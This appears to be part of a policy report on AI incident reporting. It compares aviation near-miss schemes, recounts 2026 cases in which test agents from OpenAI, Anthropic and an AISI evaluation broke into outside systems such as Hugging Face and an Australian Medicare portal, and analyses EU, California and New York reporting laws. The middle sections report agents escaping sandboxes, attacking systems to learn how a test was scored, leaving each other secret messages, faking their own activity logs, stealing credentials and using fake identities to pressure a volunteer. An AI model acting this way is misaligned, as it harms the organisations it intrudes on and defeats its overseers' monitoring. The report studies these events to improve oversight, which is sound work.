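### Aviation and other industries

US aviation has different channels for serious harm and for near-misses. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take action against them. For lesser events, the FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, which cover pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, technicians, airport workers and its own staff.

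The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1975. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it for the FAA. NASA removes details that would identify the person who reported, and the FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly entered an occupied runway therefore has a reason to report it, even if nobody else noticed.

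By 2023 the ASRS had received over two million reports, an average of more than 40,000 a year. NASA uses them to issue regular feedback on hazards, and some of the information in them was not available anywhere else. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates accidents. Like NASA, it has no regulatory authority, which has made airlines and manufacturers more willing to cooperate with it.

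Aviation also shows why it helps to have several groups report the same events. One study estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

In most of the nine industries, reporting similarly tends to be compulsory for severe harm and voluntary for near-misses, although the same system often accepts both. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies. In the Food and Drug Administration's central database, about 90% of reports come from device manufacturers that are legally required to send them. Nuclear power and civil aerospace also accept reports of dangerous conditions that have not yet led to any event, much like the AIID's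 "issues".

Wei and Heim explain the division by each scheme's purpose. A regulator needs names and the power to impose penalties if it wants to hold companies responsible, while engineers who want to learn from mistakes need candid accounts, which people seldom give to someone who can fine them. Few schemes try to serve both purposes.

Copying the ASRS does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for rail, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The rail scheme was also confidential and run by NASA, so confidentiality and a trusted administrator alone cannot explain why the aviation scheme works. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry in the design of the ASRS from an early stage.

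AI companies might behave more like railways than airlines. They compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which engineers elsewhere would need in order to learn from a near-miss. Labour unions help run one of the FAA's other schemes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI failures can also occur in banks, schools or hospitals, so no single group of workers would see most of them, whereas pilots and controllers see most failures in aviation.

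### Volume, blame and misleading counts

The simplest objection to a low threshold is that nobody will read the reports. The CVE programme already has more vulnerability reports than its participants can check, and there could be far more near-misses. A scheme that accepts everything may also fill up with ordinary product complaints.

A vague threshold creates the opposite problem, because companies can use it to avoid reporting. When US rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, some denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

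A near-miss rule that exempts events stopped by a designed safeguard could invite the same behaviour. The company usually knows much more than the registry does about why an attack failed, and it would rather credit its safeguard than the attacker's typing error. Requiring the company to name the safeguard and show that it acted would make the exemption harder to abuse.

Fear of reprisal is a main reason people do not report, and it persists even in anonymous schemes. It can also distort the record, because people may keep reporting faulty equipment but leave out their own mistakes. Wei and Heim find a consensus that organisations should not punish people for reporting their own near-misses. This protection is easier to accept when nobody was hurt than when the report also reveals a victim.

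Near-miss counts become misleading when reporting habits change. If the bank's clerks used to report one near-miss in three and a training day persuades them to report all of them, the annual total rises from three to nine even though the danger is the same. If a manager rewards low totals, the clerks will probably stop reporting and the total will fall. Near-miss counts are therefore most useful for finding particular weaknesses. They can show a trend only if the share of events that people report stays roughly constant, which a scheme can sometimes check by comparing reports with automatic logs.

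### AI agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised limits in several tests and internal evaluations, and some entered real organisations' systems. The main cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

| Event | Start | Result | First public account | Time from start |
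|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | Completed intrusion | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April, for the earliest | Three completed intrusions | Anthropic, 30 July | At least 3 months |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | Failed attempts, a near-miss | AISI, by 5 August | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | Completed intrusion | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 97 days |

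Three of the four rows are therefore not near-misses, even though the agents were doing tests or internal evaluations. A test that reaches outsiders' computers can harm them as much as any other activity.

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the test was scored. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

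Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

The near-misses came before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal OpenAI service. Security staff opened an incident, repaired what they had found and allowed testing to resume. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or understand what it implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)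 describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

A scheme that recorded only events one step from harm might well have left out the May observation, because no outside organisation was yet in obvious danger. The observation should have counted if the criterion was whether the same conditions could recur, since the agents still had the same opportunities. Important warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, as OpenAI says of its own early signals, but unauthorised internet access in a hacking test is unusual enough to record without hindsight.

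**Anthropic's three breaches.** OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. The model obtained a security company's credentials that way and used them to go further into its systems. A third model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

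The third model's decision to stop limited the damage, but it came after the intrusion, so it does not change the classification. Anthropic's explanation of the cause does not change it either, because the models intruded on the three organisations whatever the cause. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic regards the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which affects what it should fix.

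Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations on 27 July, and published its account three days later. It acted quickly once it had started looking, though the response was slow if measured from April. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, which dated from January, more than seven months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic's first review had missed a set of test sessions.

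AISI set agents a hacking challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

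This is the clearest near-miss of the four. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. The volunteer was doing the review that the software project relies on to keep bad code out, so the project's safeguard worked. But AISI could not count that safeguard as part of its own test design, and from its point of view he was an outsider who happened to be careful.

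AISI's monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The report was public by 5 August, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog (Willison, 2026).

AISI's agents began this behaviour four days after OpenAI publicly described what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Fast disclosure helps only if other organisations treat it as evidence about their own tests, as Anthropic did when it began its review.

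In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public material. It viewed aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

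Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament in November, gives the most detailed timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it was due to validating and investigating the facts.

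The OpenAI agent that hacked a Medicare web portal got into a part of the system it had no permission to use, so this was a completed intrusion rather than a near-miss. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but minor harm is a reason for a low severity rating, not for calling the incident a near-miss.

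The same agent's contact with another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, is harder to classify. In September the deputy prime minister described it as entirely normal, with access only to public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data there before it turned to the Medicare portal. If so, a rule that excludes anything a safeguard stops would leave out the failed attempt, even though it was the earliest sign of what the agent was about to do. An agent that meets an obstacle can look for a weaker target, so a blocked attempt is worth recording if the agent carries on.

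### Finding and investigating such events

Hugging Face is the only one of these victims known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants investigators to find out why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A scheme that relied on victims to report incidents would therefore miss many cases, and the developers' logs are often the only record.

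Comparisons between companies are unreliable because disclosures depend on how much each company searches and what it chooses to publish. Anthropic found its cases by searching its logs, and found another when it searched more of them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. A company that had not searched would have had no such cases to disclose. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters had made it public.

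METR's investigators knew that their report on Hugging Face might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Aviation deals with the same fear by promising confidentiality. That could work for near-misses like AISI's, but it cannot fully cover completed intrusions, because the victims need to know what an agent took and which passwords to change. A confidential scheme would need an exception for telling victims, whether or not the law also required a report.

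It is still unclear how well the fixes will prevent a recurrence. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It resumed them with a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests in which they can use tools. It calculates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the companies' own assessments, and a new model may find a way to escape that neither company has anticipated.

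METR has argued for independent investigations of the underlying causes, as The Decoder reported. Investigators would ask whether training had reinforced the behaviour, whether the planned repairs addressed the cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. Engineers can test the last question by running the same model again with one detail changed. This helps measure how close the agent came to doing something worse, and aviation has no equivalent because a pilot's flight can't be repeated exactly. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. Wei and Heim similarly recommend that companies submit a short report soon after discovering a severe AI incident, which they can correct later.

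## Which AI events must be reported by law?

Few laws require the early reports that Wei and Heim recommend. Most reporting laws apply only after serious harm, so OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face may have fallen outside them. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Legal experts also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to the hack, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

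Five duties matter most for AI companies:

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
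| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning | 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 1 January 2026 |
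| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

### What the EU means by a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
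- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The harm must have happened, so a near-miss does not qualify. The Act does not define "incident", and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it broadly. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any error could therefore become a serious incident, depending on the harm that follows.

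The draft's causal test is much like the AI Incident Database's but-for test. The AI system can also cause the harm indirectly, for example by misreading a scan and leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission would limit this to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

How severe the harm must be varies widely by type. An unplanned hospital stay can count as serious harm to health. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, which in the Commission's examples means that physical equipment must be rebuilt or that records such as patient data are permanently lost. If an AI system cut a city's power for a day and engineers fully restored it, the power cut alone would probably not qualify, but a death in a hospital that lost power would.

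The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental-rights law to be serious to be reportable. The Commission's draft would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft also uses the example of one person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score to illustrate indirect causation, but that refusal alone would probably be too small to report.

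Under the draft, whether property damage counts depends on whether it stops the owner from using the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These criteria are easier to apply to a crashed car than to stolen money, which has no purchase price. The Commission also considers the effect on people's livelihoods, so a theft that ruined someone financially might count anyway.

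### High-risk AI systems

Article 73 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some have listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and others are safety components of products such as machinery. A bank's customer-service chatbot would normally fall into neither group, so its provider would have no duty to report under Article 73 even if thieves used it to steal from forty customers.

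The provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 73* requires the report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries.

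The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A company that wants to retrain a faulty model overnight would therefore have to contact them first.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the old start date of 2 August 2026, as did the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

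Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk rules, so its formal start date may not have moved. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

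Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, although the Commission has had the power to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty.

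The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 explicitly excludes these models. The exclusion matters because the Act defines a serious incident by what an AI *system* does, while Article 55 is about *models*. An agent's behaviour can probably count as a system's, because an agent combines a model with other software, but the Act doesn't explain how the definition applies to models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter includes a commitment to report serious incidents, with deadlines that match those in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

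- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

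Article 73 has no five-day deadline, and none of the four harms in Article 3(49) is a cybersecurity breach. The Code may therefore commit its signatories to report more than the Act requires. But a voluntary code cannot change the Act's definition, and a signatory could argue that the Code's five-day deadline applies only when a breach has also caused one of the listed harms. A company that contained a break-in and lost nothing would have an incentive to read it that way.

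### Whether the EU duty covered the 2026 agent events

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording makes it uncertain whether even the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Nobody died, and there is no known irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. The agents did obtain some private data, and if it included Europeans' personal data, the intrusion might have led to a breach of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But under the narrow reading the Commission proposes for high-risk systems, the breach would also have to be large.

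It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover unreleased models. The Act treats a company as the provider of a model that it has placed on the EU market. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it had not yet released. If the next intrusion involves only a model that nobody outside the company has used, the company could claim that no duty applies yet. But Article 55 supports the opposite reading, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its use.

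OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials described these as bilateral contacts and were still considering whether to follow up more formally.

At least one formal report exists. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, the German wiki that its agents took over. Outside researchers had attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The report is not public. Regnier would not say when it arrived, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

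OpenAI sent no such report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have judged that the wiki takeover met the threshold and the RubyGems incident did not. It may instead have reported the takeover as a precaution, so the filing doesn't show that the company accepted a duty to report.

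The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, not incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered about their agents' intrusions insufficient. These requests are a preliminary step, and there is no sign yet of a fine for failing to report an incident.

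### California's four categories

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
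| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

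The amount of harm the second category requires is not entirely certain. KQED took it to mean catastrophic harm, which is the natural reading, since a single injury would hardly mean that a risk of 50 deaths had materialised. But the legislature wrote "harm" without repeating the figures, so a regulator might argue that a lesser harm from the same danger is enough.

ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm. But the second category can include purely financial harm, and the fourth covers deceptive conduct by a model. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition sets too high a bar for employees who want to raise concerns. Her list also omits the deception category, though her criticism is fair for the others.

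California's law also says that a model's output does not create a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't discount dangerous information from its own model just because a competitor's model gives the same answer. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, by contrast, counts other AI models as alternative sources.

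### Why California received no report about Hugging Face

Only the fourth category could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The law's exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. Mission Local, recounting METR's findings, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test doesn't seem to have been designed to elicit that.

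OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to get test answers rather than deceive the company, or that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The second argument is hard to assess because the law gives no measure of "materially increased". Snow's office did not explain in detail which condition the incident failed to meet. Snow made his comments roughly two weeks before METR published its report, so his office may not have known about the faked logs at the time.

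OpenAI would have had to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty covers any incident "pertaining to" a frontier model, so it applies to unreleased models, which the EU's duty does not cover on its narrower reading.

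Two other parts of the law could bring such events to the state's attention. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers with revenue above $500 million must send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned Hugging Face in one.

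Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for failing to do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. In the EU, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Filings and enforcement in California

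The number of incident reports filed under SB 53 is not public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. The State of California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows that due date but no filing yet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

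The Midas Project, a campaign group, has accused OpenAI of breaking a different part of California's AI safety law, the requirement that companies follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group alleges that OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier, including one for loss of control, and then published none for three releases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI is confident it complies. A framework must also describe how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that promised in its framework to report more than the law requires could be penalized for breaking that promise.

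On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The claims are public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), not failure to file an incident report. The state wants a court to impose penalties and order changes to the company's practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

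The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80, which is the closest thing to a statistic on unreported events. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest because it opened an investigation.

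### New York's two versions

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a much broader reporting requirement than California's. A developer would have had to report an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The listed events included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of its controls. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met that test, and a theft of weights might have met it on the day it happened.

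New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. CalMatters (2025) relayed a report that the amendments would largely align it with California's language, and the amended law appears to use the same four categories. The main difference is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline applies only to events in those categories, so New York probably wouldn't receive a report of another incident like the Hugging Face one either.

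New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there have been no filings or penalties under it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, regardless of its severity or whether anyone has been hurt. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

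Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update. These duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027. ENISA does not appear to have published figures on reports about AI products.

The Act has no general exemption for AI. It covers an AI assistant installed on a laptop and the manufacturer's servers that the assistant needs to work. It may not cover a chatbot used only through a website, because it treats remote processing as part of a product and generally leaves standalone online services to other laws. It covers free software only if someone supplies it commercially.

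CISA knew of no exploitation of the flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools when Amazon published the record in August, so a similar flaw today would not trigger a report. If thieves started using it on customers' computers, Amazon would have 24 hours to send a warning, provided the free package counts as a commercial product. Under the AI Act, the same thefts might never require a report.

It is less clear whether a jailbreak that criminals use must be reported. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include weak safeguards. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own account has permission to use the system, though not in that way. The Act was written with break-ins in mind, and a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that none has occurred.

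### Three events under each law

| Duty | Jailbreak with no known use | Agent's intrusion, nobody injured | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only if a high-risk system caused a listed harm | Only if a high-risk system then caused a listed harm |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Unclear | Unclear, but the Code suggests yes, within five days |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it meets the deception test or causes catastrophic damage | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm results |
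| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Possibly, by the maker of the software that the agent exploited | Unclear |

The jailbreak is the easiest case, because a researcher who finds one and tells the company has caused no harm and exploited nobody's system. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act also exempts vulnerabilities discovered through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting. The Act still lets the company notify the authorities voluntarily, as it does for near-misses.

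It is unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a system counts as a "malicious actor" under the Cyber Resilience Act. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for fetching software packages. If a criminal had done that after 11 September, the tool's maker would have had to report it. But an agent trying to raise a test score has no criminal behind it, and the company running it did not intend the attack. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw anyway, because it is just as dangerous to the manufacturer's other customers.

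An organisation that an AI agent breaks into may itself have to report the breach. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that breach-notification rules apply as they would if the intruder were human. Under the EU's data-protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data that poses a risk to people. The organisation can report the intrusion only if it notices it.

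A harm-based trigger suits some events poorly, such as the theft of model weights. Suppose a gang copies a model's weights in March and uses them the following year in an attack that injures someone. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when the injury occurs. By then the gang has had the model for months, and the developer may never learn that it was used in the attack, so a developer could reasonably expect never to report the theft.

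The whistleblower section of the same law has a second definition of critical safety incident, which also counts theft of weights that causes loss of property. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not extend the duty to report. In the EU, a developer could argue that copying weights is not serious harm to property, because its own copy still works. The Code's five-day deadline avoids this problem for signatories if it applies to every serious theft of weights.

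### Narrow and broad triggers

The main arguments for narrow triggers are that they limit the number of reports and make it clearer when one is required. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The European Commission argues that the focus on serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action. Companies find it easier to establish that somebody has died than that a model's behaviour has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

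Supporters of broader triggers reply that a report after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it called on California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to Jackson Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI has argued that audits under SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents, but this is harder to establish than Wiener's claim about reporting.

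The volume argument is strong against a duty to report every refused prompt or failed attack, but weak against a duty to report completed intrusions into other organisations' systems. Even if all 80 or so incidents in California's complaint had required a report, the total would be tiny beside the 40,000 reports a year that the US aviation scheme has handled on average. A completed intrusion is also fairly easy to define, so the rule would not depend on anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. The Cyber Resilience Act already works this way for exploited vulnerabilities.

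Blocked attempts and suspicious behaviour inside a company are harder to define, and a voluntary, confidential scheme may suit them better. Theft of model weights is rare and serious enough to justify a mandatory report even if no harm has followed, as the Code of Practice seems to assume.

A broader trigger would still rely on the company to notice an event and admit it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 events largely fit this pattern. Reuters, for example, exposed the wiki takeover.

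## How would one triage procedure classify real AI cases?

A person who finds a flaw in an AI system may have to describe it separately to several organisations, because each asks different questions and applies different tests. Some researchers have proposed a common report, which would avoid this repetition but still leave each recipient to decide how to respond.

### Proposals for a common report

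The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and others, drew attention to the lack of shared reporting channels. *FLARE-AI*, of which Longpre is also a lead author, builds on that work and presents an open-source online form. The paper defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE programme's definition has almost the same wording but covers only security policies. FLARE-AI's wider definition plainly includes jailbreaks, whether or not a chatbot's content rules count as a matter of security.

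The team compared 12 existing reporting systems. MITRE's form had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had seven. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although report recipients told the team they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

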